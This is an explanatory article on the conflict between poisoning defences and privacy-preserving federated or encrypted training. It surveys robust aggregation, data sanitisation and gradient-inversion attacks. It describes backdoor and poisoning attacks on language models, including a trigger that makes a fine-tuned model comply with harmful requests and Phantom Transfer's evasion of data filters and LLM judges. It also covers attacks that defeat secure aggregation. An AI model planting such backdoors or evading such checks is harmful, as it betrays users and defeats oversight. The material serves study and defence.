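# Robust machine learning and encrypted training: why defences against poisoning need data or gradients that privacy designs hide

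## What are poisoning, robust training and encrypted training?

Robust training aims to produce a sound model from data or participants that nobody can fully trust. Encrypted training uses cryptography or protected hardware to hide individual data, or values computed from them, from the party running the training. A group of hospitals building a diagnostic model might well want both, since one hospital's records could be corrupt and none is allowed to show its records to the others. The two aims conflict because many defences against corrupt data examine contributions one at a time, which encrypted training is designed to prevent.

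### Gradients and federated rounds

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

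w ← w − η ∇F(w)

Here w is the vector of parameters, F is the loss and η, the learning rate, scales the step. Most training computes each step on a small batch of examples, and the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. Every example therefore influences the model, but the average alone does not show how each example changed it.

Federated learning spreads this work over many machines, called clients, each of which keeps its own data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that would make good training data and that their owners may not want to upload. Their algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. A central server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current parameters to them. Each client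 takes some ordinary training steps on its own data and sends back the parameters it ends up with. The server then averages what it receives:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

In this sum, w_k is the result from client k, n_k is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total across the clients taking part. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. If every client takes part and takes one step on all its data, the result is the same as one gradient step on the pooled dataset. In the experiments, letting clients take more steps between averages cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. A client can instead send the change in its parameters, or a gradient, and that vector is called its update.

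The clients may be millions of phones or a handful of organisations, and their datasets usually differ. One person's messages, for example, are a poor sample of everyone's. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) give the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases, and warn that a detector looking for unusual updates may struggle to tell this natural variation from an attack.

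McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates as one of the practical problems of a real deployment, but left the problem out of scope. A good deal of later research addresses it.

### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting training data or training updates so that the resulting model fails or misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training examples. The crudest method is to flip labels, such as labelling pictures of cats as dogs. Subtler "clean-label" attacks alter the examples but keep their labels. In update poisoning, which NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker can corrupt updates without touching the data, because a hostile client in a federated round can send any vector as its update.

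Update poisoning gives an attacker more freedom than data poisoning, because the client can send any vector it likes, not just one that the prescribed training code produces from bad data. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted clients report +1 for some parameter and the tenth reports −99. The average is −9, so a single client has reversed the sign of the update. According to *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a malicious client that knew the others' updates could easily replace the whole global model. An attacker may be able to estimate those updates, because honest updates barely change from one round to the next once the model is close to convergence. Researchers call a participant that may send anything, through malice or fault, a Byzantine client, after a classic problem about reaching agreement when some parties are unreliable.

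Attackers also have different goals. Some try to ruin the model's overall accuracy. NIST notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal such an attack, and that in federated learning it tends to require control of a large share of the clients. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then it does what the attacker wants. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier assigned patched images to the attacker's class. An ordinary test set contains no patched images, so the accuracy score doesn't reveal the backdoor. Targeted attacks without a trigger change the prediction on a few inputs picked in advance.

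Earlier work on large language models assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training text to plant a backdoor, which would be an impractical amount for the biggest models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. Adding 100 documents did not create a backdoor, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments that such models process.

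The researchers chose gibberish, a mild payload, because they could measure it during pretraining. But when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. The small fraction of poisoned data matters for encrypted training because it will hardly change any summary of the whole dataset, so a person or program has to look at the documents themselves.

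In NIST's view, real-world poisoning is still difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. Documented cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016, and mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Poisoning can do more harm now that models act on computers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft security research on coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine.

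Robust training covers defences against poisoning. A defender can sanitise the data by finding and removing suspicious examples before training, or change the training procedure so that a few examples have less influence. In federated learning, defenders usually replace the plain average of updates with a robust aggregation rule, such as the median, that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates.

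### Ways of hiding the inputs

Federated learning on its own hides only the raw data. The server still receives every client's update, which can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hostile server can inspect those updates without secure aggregation.

**Secure aggregation** lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol for phones in which the clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. The clients hold the keys behind the masks, so a server that follows the protocol cannot unmask a single update. Phones cannot authenticate one another directly, so the server relays the public keys from which they derive the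 masks. A server that cheated at that stage by substituting its own keys could bypass the protection. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of Google's system, adds that updates stay protected even in the memory of the machines that aggregate them.

**Homomorphic encryption (HE)** allows computation on ciphertexts. Decrypting the output gives the same result as running the computation on the plaintexts. HE hides the inputs from whoever does the computing. The secret key stays with the data owner or with the clients, who may each hold only a piece of it. A server that obtained the whole key could read everything encrypted under it.

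**Multiparty computation (MPC)** lets several parties compute jointly on their inputs without revealing them to each other. Many protocols use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that any t pieces recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing. Secret sharing needs no master key, but the value stays secret only if fewer than t holders pool their pieces. Operators therefore try to place the pieces with organisations that have little reason to collude. Secure aggregation is a narrow kind of MPC that computes only an aggregate, such as a sum.

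A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a processor feature that isolates a program's memory from the machine's operator and lets outsiders check which program is running. Clients encrypt their data so that only the checked program can decrypt it, and the keys stay inside the protected part of the chip. The program works on plaintext, which sets TEEs apart from the cryptographic methods. Clients must trust the chip's maker and the program's code.

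Differential privacy (DP) is often listed alongside secure aggregation, HE, MPC and TEEs. Those methods control who sees the inputs during training, but they do not limit what the finished model reveals. NIST points out that people who query a model trained under full cryptographic protection may still extract information about its training data. DP adds noise so that one person's data changes the distribution of outputs only slightly, which limits what anyone can infer from the result. It does not necessarily hide inputs from the server. In one common arrangement, the server sees every update without noise and adds the noise itself. In another, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the server sees only noisy versions. Many designs use DP and encryption together.

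### Two threat models that collide

A threat model specifies who might misbehave and how. Work on privacy typically assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. In *Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks* (2023), for instance, such a server may store and analyse each user's update separately, but may not alter the model's architecture or send out a false global model. The clients are often assumed to follow the protocol too. Bonawitz and colleagues considered servers that lie about which phones have dropped out and servers that can read some users' memory, but in every case they analysed, the users follow the protocol.

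Work on robustness reverses this, treating the server as the defender and the clients as possible attackers. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* argues that a rational server operator has no interest in damaging its own model, while clients may alter their data or updates, alone or in collusion.

Either assumption is reasonable alone, but a real deployment may well face both dangers. The threat model in *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme for federated learning on encrypted models, includes both a curious server that tries to reconstruct private data and malicious clients that send crafted parameters. It also includes an attack that exists only because of the encryption, in which a malicious client can make decryption fail for everyone by submitting a malformed ciphertext or key share.

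Robust training and encrypted training conflict because the server has to learn something about individual updates and compare them to catch a malicious client, but the system has to hide those updates from the server to protect honest clients. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes the conflict in almost the same terms. The standard robust aggregation rules were developed mostly without considering privacy, and according to *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) they assume access to raw or lightly processed updates. Under secure aggregation, the server gets only one vector per group of clients, with any hostile update already mixed in. However, a comparison may need only a few statistics about each update, such as its distance from the others, and these reveal less than the update itself.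 Most attempts to reconcile robustness with privacy try to make use of this.

### Two settings

The form of the conflict depends on what is hidden. In **federated training with hidden updates**, each client keeps its data and computes its update unencrypted, and the update is hidden once it leaves the device. The server usually still sees the sum of the updates and the new global model, so it can at least test the model after each round. Attackers can poison both the data and the updates.

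In **outsourced or joint training on encrypted data**, the owners encrypt or secret-share their training examples, and other machines train on them. A single company might rent a cloud provider's computers for this, or several banks might split their records among a few servers that train one shared model. The gradients are hidden, and the finished model may be too. If the protocol forces every party to compute correctly, a bank cannot make up a gradient, because it supplies only data. But it can still supply bad data, and nobody else can read the examples to check them. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) cites earlier work in which data poisoning attacks succeed against models trained by secure multi-party computation (MPC).

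Outsourcing training adds another possible attacker, the hired trainer. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) treat this attacker as controlling the whole training procedure. Encryption can hide the customer's data from the trainer, but it does not by itself prove that the trainer ran the right computation. The customer can check the model's accuracy on a separate dataset, but a model with a well-made backdoor would pass.

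## Why do defences need to see data or gradients?

To defend against poisoning, a defender looks for contributions that don't fit with the rest, either among the training examples or among the updates that clients compute from them. Depending on the method, the defender may need to see a whole training image or only a few numbers per client.

### Methods that read the training data

The simplest defence, sanitisation, deletes outliers before training starts. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two versions of it for classifiers with two classes. Both start from the centroid of each class, μ_y, which is the average feature vector of the examples with label y. The sphere defence keeps an example x with label y only if it lies close enough to its centroid:

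‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

The slab defence measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids:

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

Here −y is the other class, the angle brackets are a dot product, and r_y and s_y are thresholds that the defender sets, for example to discard 30% of the data. To apply either rule, the defender needs the features and label of every example.

The defender also needs accurate centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defence the true centroids. On two image datasets, none of their attacks could then push the test error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data added. A real defender doesn't know the true centroids and has to compute them from the poisoned dataset, so the attacker can shift them towards the poison. With 30% poison, this raised the error to 40% on one of those datasets, which involved telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Film reviews were harder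 to protect because text has many irrelevant features that give an attacker room to evade the filter. Adding 3% poison to the reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the defence had the true centroids.

A small backdoor trigger barely changes an image's raw features, so later methods look at how the network responds to the image. The last hidden layer turns each input into a vector, its representation, from which the final layer picks a class. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a poisoned image and a genuine one can get the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The network learns to recognise real speed-limit signs by their own features and the poisoned pictures by the features of a stop sign plus a sticker,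 so the two kinds of picture tend to produce different representations.

To use this, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it again and records the last-layer activations. For each label, the defender compresses these vectors to fewer dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres m_1, …, m_k so as to minimise

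Σ_i min_c ‖a_i − m_c‖²

where a_i is the compressed vector for example i. If the class contains poison, most of it should end up in one group. However, k-means returns two groups whether or not anybody has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs a further test, such as whether one group is suspiciously small. The overview also gives a case where the method fails. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a trigger of a single pixel leaves the poisoned and clean vectors poorly separated.

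Spectral signatures use the same representations but rank the examples instead of grouping them. The calculation, which *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out for models that process program code, runs separately for each label. The defender averages the representations R(x_i) of the examples with that label to get R̂, then stacks the differences R(x_i) − R̂ as the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector of this matrix, v, is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each example gets the score

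τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²

Poisoned examples share a trigger, which shifts their representations in a similar direction. If the shift is large enough, it becomes the main direction of variation, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry reported that this removed many, and often all, of the poisoned examples. The error rate on inputs with the trigger fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

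Attackers soon found poison that leaves less of a trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the defence with the poisoned class already identified. That class contained 100 poisoned images, and the defence could flag 135 images as suspicious, but it caught none of the poison for most of the pairs of classes tested. The trace may also lie along a direction other than the top one, so *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) repeats the ranking with several singular vectors.

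### Methods that read the updates

In federated learning the examples stay with the clients, so the server has only the updates to work with. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine client. The reason is simple algebra. Suppose the server computes Σ λ_i g_i, where g_i is the update from client i and λ_i is a fixed weight other than zero. A client k that knows the other updates can make the result equal any vector u by sending

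g_k = (u − Σ_{i≠k} λ_i g_i) / λ_k

If five clients send the one-number updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −9, the four honest values add up to 4.0, but the −9 brings the total to −5.0 and the mean to −1.0. Applying that mean moves the model in the wrong direction.

The median of the same five numbers is 1.0. Real updates have many entries, and the coordinate-wise median handles each one separately:

u_j = median(g_1,j, …, g_n,j)

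where g_i,j is entry j of the update from client i. The trimmed mean instead removes the largest and smallest fraction β of the values in each coordinate and averages the rest:

u_j = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) · Σ_{g ∈ U_j} g

where U_j holds the values that remain. With β = 0.2, the server drops −9 and 1.1 and gets 0.97. Both rules need to know how the clients' values rank in every coordinate, so a model with a million parameters requires a million separate comparisons across the clients.

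*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives error rates for the trimmed mean and the median. If a fraction α of the n clients is Byzantine and each client holds s examples, the error of the trimmed mean is of order α/√s + 1/√(sn), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better than this order. The median has an extra term of 1/s but needs weaker assumptions about the data. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term, so only more data per client reduces the damage from a fixed share of attackers.

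Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, treats each update as a whole. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates and gives each client a score:

score(i) = Σ_{j ∈ N_i} ‖g_i − g_j‖²

Here N_i contains the n − f − 2 other updates closest to g_i, and f is the number of attackers the server assumes. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

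With five clients and one assumed attacker, each client's score is the sum of the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. A client that sent 1.0 is at distance 0 from the other 1.0 and 0.1 from its next nearest neighbour, so its score is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The clients that sent 1.1 and 0.9 each score 0.02. The attacker's nearest neighbours are 0.9 and 1.0, at distances of 9.9 and 10, so its score is 98.01 + 100 = 198.01. Krum outputs 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

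Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, so it discards less of the honest clients' work than Krum does. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), the original Krum rule requires f < (n − 2)/2, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five clients. The version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) counts one more neighbour and tolerates any number of attackers below half of the clients. Krum's running time grows with the square of the number of clients because the server compares every pair of updates.

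The median and trimmed mean are fast. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that they are also simple, but do worse as models grow. If an attacker shifts each of d coordinates by a small amount δ, no single coordinate looks strange, but the whole vector moves by δ√d, which is about 32,000δ for a network with a billion parameters.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, propose a rule called RandEigen whose worst-case error does not grow with d. It finds the direction u in which the updates vary most, the dominant eigenvector of their covariance matrix, and removes each update with probability

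p_i = |⟨g_i − μ, u⟩| / max_k |⟨g_k − μ, u⟩|

where μ is the mean of the updates. The update farthest from the mean along u is certain to go. The server then recomputes u and repeats, usually until the variance along it settles. This is close to the spectral-signature calculation, with gradients in place of representations. Earlier filters of this kind were too slow for large models, so RandEigen first compresses the updates with a random projection that roughly preserves distances. The server still needs the full updates, both to compress them and to average the ones it keeps.

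*FLTrust* (2020) relies on a reference instead of on the other clients. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and computes its own update g_0 on it in every round. Each client gets a trust score based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

t_i = max(0, ⟨g_i, g_0⟩ / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_0‖))

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

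g = Σ t_i (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ t_i

If the server's own update is 1.0 in the five-client example, the update of −9 has a cosine similarity of −1 with it and gets no weight. In tests on six datasets, FLTrust trained models as good as those plain averaging produces when there is no attack, even when a large fraction of the clients were malicious.

Other servers cluster the updates. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that split the updates into two groups with k-means and keep the larger one. Its own method uses a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It projects all the updates onto the two directions of greatest variance and uses the distances between the known honest clients' updates to decide how close together a group of updates should be.

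### Why one total is not enough

The methods measure different things, but each one compares a contribution with something else:

| Method | What the defender measures | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Each example's features and label | Centroids of the classes |
| Activation clustering | Each example's last-layer activations | Other examples with the same label |
| Spectral signatures | Each example's projection on the top singular vector | Other examples with the same label |
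| Median and trimmed mean | Rank of each client's value in every coordinate | Other clients' values |
| Krum | Squared distances between whole updates | The nearest other updates |
| RandEigen | Each update's projection on the dominant eigenvector | The mean update |
| FLTrust | Each update's direction and length | The server's own update |
| Clustering of updates | Distances or angles between updates | Other updates, sometimes from known honest clients |

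The value −9 looks suspicious only because the other four clients sent values near 1. If all five had sent −1.0, the total would also be −5.0, and that might be a good step. A server that sees only the total cannot tell these two cases apart. To do so, it needs the five values, or at least some measurement of each.

A few defences need less comparison. A server can cap the length of every update, train with differential privacy so that no single contribution has much influence, or test the finished model. But someone still has to check each update to enforce the cap.

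### Why defenders could take access for granted

Most of these methods come from settings where the defender already had the data. In two of the three training settings that Cinà and colleagues describe, the user runs the training but collects examples from outside, because gathering and labelling them in-house costs too much. An outside source may have poisoned the examples, but once they are on the user's own machines, scanning them takes only computing time and reveals nothing to anyone new.

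The same goes for ordinary security advice, such as the audit trails recommended in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022). These record which users handled which data, so that the operator can find and exclude the culprit after an attack. This works only if the operator can connect a bad example with the person who supplied it.

Work on Byzantine clients made a similar assumption for a different reason. Blanchard and colleagues studied training that was spread over many machines because the data and models had become too big for one. The server has to receive every machine's gradient anyway, so a rule that compares gradients needs no extra access. Lee and colleagues still assume an honest server, which is sensible when a company trains on its own cluster but less so when the gradients come from other people's phones.

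### How well inspection works with full access

Even a server that sees everything can have trouble telling a malicious client from an unusual one. The usual definition of a robust rule makes this precise. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a version in which, for any set S of n − f clients that might be the honest ones, the output A must satisfy

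‖A − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i ∈ S} ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖²

where ḡ_S is the average update in S. The right-hand side is a constant κ times the variance of the honest updates. If honest clients all send nearly the same thing, an attacker can do little damage. If their data are non-IID and their updates are far apart, the guarantee loosens in proportion, and poison can hide within the normal spread.

The server also has to guess f, the number of attackers. Chen and colleagues proved that a guess f̂ below the true number can make the result arbitrarily bad. In the five-client example, if a second client sends −9 in place of a 1.0, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end still includes one −9 and returns about −2.4. Guessing too high is safer but reduces accuracy, since κ can be no smaller than f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 clients and 5 attackers, this lower bound is 0.06 for a correct guess and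 0.46 for a guess of 30.

Clustering avoids the guess but has other problems. Zhang and colleagues note that k-means splits the updates into two groups even in a round with no attack, so the server may discard honest updates. When attackers outnumber honest clients, a server that keeps the larger group keeps the malicious updates. Methods that look for dense groups can also fail, because honest updates from varied data are often scattered while coordinated malicious ones are close together.

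An attacker can exploit the spread among honest clients' updates without knowing which rule the server uses. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tests an attack in which the malicious clients do not communicate with each other and see only their own data and the global models that every client receives. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack got past eight defences. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the stronger version of the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. FLAME is a defence that clusters updates.

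| Server's rule | Loss on MNIST | Loss on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 |

The older and simpler rules lost a lot of accuracy, but FLAME did little better than no defence. On MNIST, 5% malicious clients were enough to break FLAME and four other defences. It is unclear whether an attacker could control 20% of the clients, which would mean compromising 200,000 phones in a system with a million. Mouri and colleagues argue that ordinary malware could do it, since the infected phones don't need to coordinate.

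FLTrust held up best, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it to anyone who can collect a trusted root dataset, which is a demanding condition. When they made the mix of classes in the root dataset more lopsided, accuracy on a shopping dataset fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. They also object that collecting such a dataset conflicts with federated learning's aim of keeping client data off the server. Chen and colleagues share this worry, because useful reference examples may closely resemble the clients' private ones. For servers without a root dataset, Mouri and colleagues suggest Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

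RandEigen's results are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues tested it against an attack designed to beat earlier filters of the same type, again with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at 93.4% with RandEigen but was about 10% with two older filters, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. RandEigen took around two seconds per round, while the older filters took more than thirty. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by less than 2%. It still worked with up to a third of the clients malicious, although the proof covers only fractions up to one twelfth.

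RandEigen also worked when one party held all the data, cutting the success rate of two data-poisoning attacks from over 85% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues did not test it against XFED, an attack designed to stay within the range of honest updates. They also warn that an attack might reach its goal without moving the average much in any one step, and RandEigen's guarantee does not cover such attacks.

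Reading the data directly has a similar limit. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built fine-tuning datasets of short, ordinary answers that made language models favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They filtered out any answer that visibly referred to the target. The attack survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random.

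No filter based on word counts or on a language model's judgement caught more than 6% of the examples poisoned by Phantom Transfer, even when the researchers told the judging model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The same filters caught every poisoned example in most of the tests on earlier attacks. Rewriting all the answers with another model weakened Phantom Transfer in many cases but did not reliably stop it.

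Activation clustering and spectral signatures did not stop it either. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini, the model they had trained on the filtered data, to name its favourites in various categories, and counted how often it chose the target:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
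| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |

Spectral signatures did no better than deleting examples at random. This test was hard for both methods because every example in these datasets was poisoned, which left no clean majority to compare with. Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored dataset in which half the examples were clean, but the backdoor still survived the other defences, the fully informed judge and the rewriting.

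Phantom Transfer's strength depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, whereas a few hundred documents were enough for the backdoors of Souly and colleagues at any scale. A Phantom Transfer attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data, but a defender who read all of it might still find nothing to remove.

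## Why hide gradients at all?

All of these defences would keep working if clients let the server see their updates, which are long lists of numbers. But the server also has the model, and it can often use the two together to reconstruct training examples, such as photographs and messages, that never left the clients' devices.

### How a gradient carries its data

The leak is easiest to see in a fully connected layer, which computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant, the bias. Suppose a client trains on one example, and let h be the input to the layer. For output j, the gradient has two parts:

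weights: r_j = δ_j h

bias: s_j = δ_j

Here δ_j is the rate at which the loss rises with output j. Dividing r_j by s_j gives the layer's input, h. If h is (0.2, 0.9) and δ_j is 0.5, the client sends r_j = (0.1, 0.45) and s_j = 0.5, and the server recovers h with two divisions. In the first layer, h is the training example.

With a batch of examples, the same division gives a mixture, which Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, write as

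r_j / s_j = Σ_i α_ij h_i, where Σ_i α_ij = 1

and h_i is the layer's input for example i. Each output mixes the same few inputs in different proportions, so a layer with hundreds of outputs gives the server hundreds of mixtures to unpick.

The gradient of a classifier's last layer also reveals labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example adds to the bias gradient for class c its predicted probability of c, minus 1 if c is its true label. Only examples of class c can make the total negative, so a negative entry proves that the batch contained at least one example of c. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) used this to recover every label in a client's batch of five sketches, although the sketches they reconstructed looked more like typical members of each class than like the client's own drawings.

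Language models leak in a simpler way, because their gradients show which tokens the client used. A model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and looks up the rows for the tokens it reads. The other rows don't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, used the rows with nonzero gradients to identify 866 of 921 tokens, with no false positives. Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, which gives almost every row a nonzero gradient. The researchers still found 875 of 906 tokens in that case, but only about a fifth of the tokens they picked out were tokens the client had used.

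### Gradient inversion

A list of tokens is not yet a sentence, and a mixture of images is not yet a photograph. Gradient inversion attacks try to reconstruct the examples themselves. In the version that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, the attacker starts with random noise as a guess, computes the gradient the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the observed one:

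min over x, y of d(∇L(x, y), g)

where g is the client's gradient, L is the loss, x and y are the guessed input and label, and d is a distance. Geiping and colleagues later compared the directions of the gradients instead of their raw values and added a preference for smooth images, which made the attack work on larger pictures and networks.

Text is harder to recover by gradual adjustment, because a slightly wrong pixel does little harm but there is no word halfway between two others. DAGER, an attack from 2024, uses algebra instead. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, the gradient of one of the matrices in an attention layer factors as

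∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

where each row of Z represents one token of the client's text, W_Q is the matrix, and Q = Z W_Q. The columns of this gradient are therefore combinations of the token representations. DAGER goes through candidate tokens and keeps those whose representations lie in the space that the columns span. According to Shrikanth and colleagues, it can recover batches of up to 128 sentences, but it stops working when the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, the length of each representation. At that point the columns can span the whole space, and every candidate passes.

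DAGER's yes-or-no test is also sensitive to small errors in the gradient. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a distance. The attack adjusts a guessed embedding z to shrink ‖z − Pz‖, where P projects onto the same space, and picks tokens only afterwards. When noise was added to the gradients, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER still scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap at noise levels up to a standard deviation of 0.001. TIGER also reached 60% on batches of 16 sequences for encoder models, where every token's representation depends on the whole text and DAGER's search scales poorly.

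### Stealing text from an average

DAGER and TIGER assume that the attacker sees one client's update, which secure aggregation would prevent. Shrikanth and colleagues attacked the average instead, and their attacker was another client rather than the server. Every client receives the model before and after a round, θ_t and θ_{t+1}, so it can work out the average gradient G and then remove its own contribution:

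G = (θ_t − θ_{t+1}) / η

R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1)

Here η is the learning rate, c is the number of clients, and R is the average gradient of the other clients. Secure aggregation would not help, because the attacker doesn't need any individual update.

To recover sentences from R, the attacker first lists the tokens and searches for plausible sentences made from them. It then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether R contains that gradient at a consistent scale for several of the sentence's tokens. Finally, it subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches what is left. In one test on 128 film-review sentences from four clients, the first pass found 51 sentences, and repeated subtraction raised the total to 100.

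The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly, from averages over up to four times more tokens than the model's hidden dimension. DAGER and two other attacks recovered no complete sentences in the same tests. The researchers also extracted names, phone numbers and a street address from an average over 128 sentences of Enron emails.

These results require the clients to fine-tune the whole model, and the full attack works only on architectures such as Pythia and GPT-J, which run the two halves of each block in parallel. A reduced version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences as genuine, but only 38 were exactly right. The derivation assumes that each client sends the gradient of a single step, although the results did not change across 20 settings with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. Recovery fell to a little over 40% with 512 sentences in the average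 and approached zero for much larger averages. It also fell to zero at every noise level tested, and when the server used FedAdam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the average. The researchers warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

A service with thousands of phones per round is therefore much safer from this attack than a few hospitals fine-tuning a language model together, so the hospitals can't assume that averaging hides their records. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) similarly concludes that a server trying to backdoor a question-answering model could still learn about the distribution of the clients' data from aggregated gradients alone.

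### Servers that send different models

A dishonest server can go further and turn the sum into a single client's update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed how. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases to a negative number, the layer outputs zero whatever the data, and its gradient is zero too. The server sends the real model to its target and a dead model of this kind to everyone else:

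0 + 0 + … + g_target = g_target

The secure aggregation protocol adds the updates correctly, but the server still obtains the target's gradient, however many other clients take part, and can then try to invert it. If clients send whole models after several local steps, the others return the dead model unchanged, so the server subtracts those copies from the sum.

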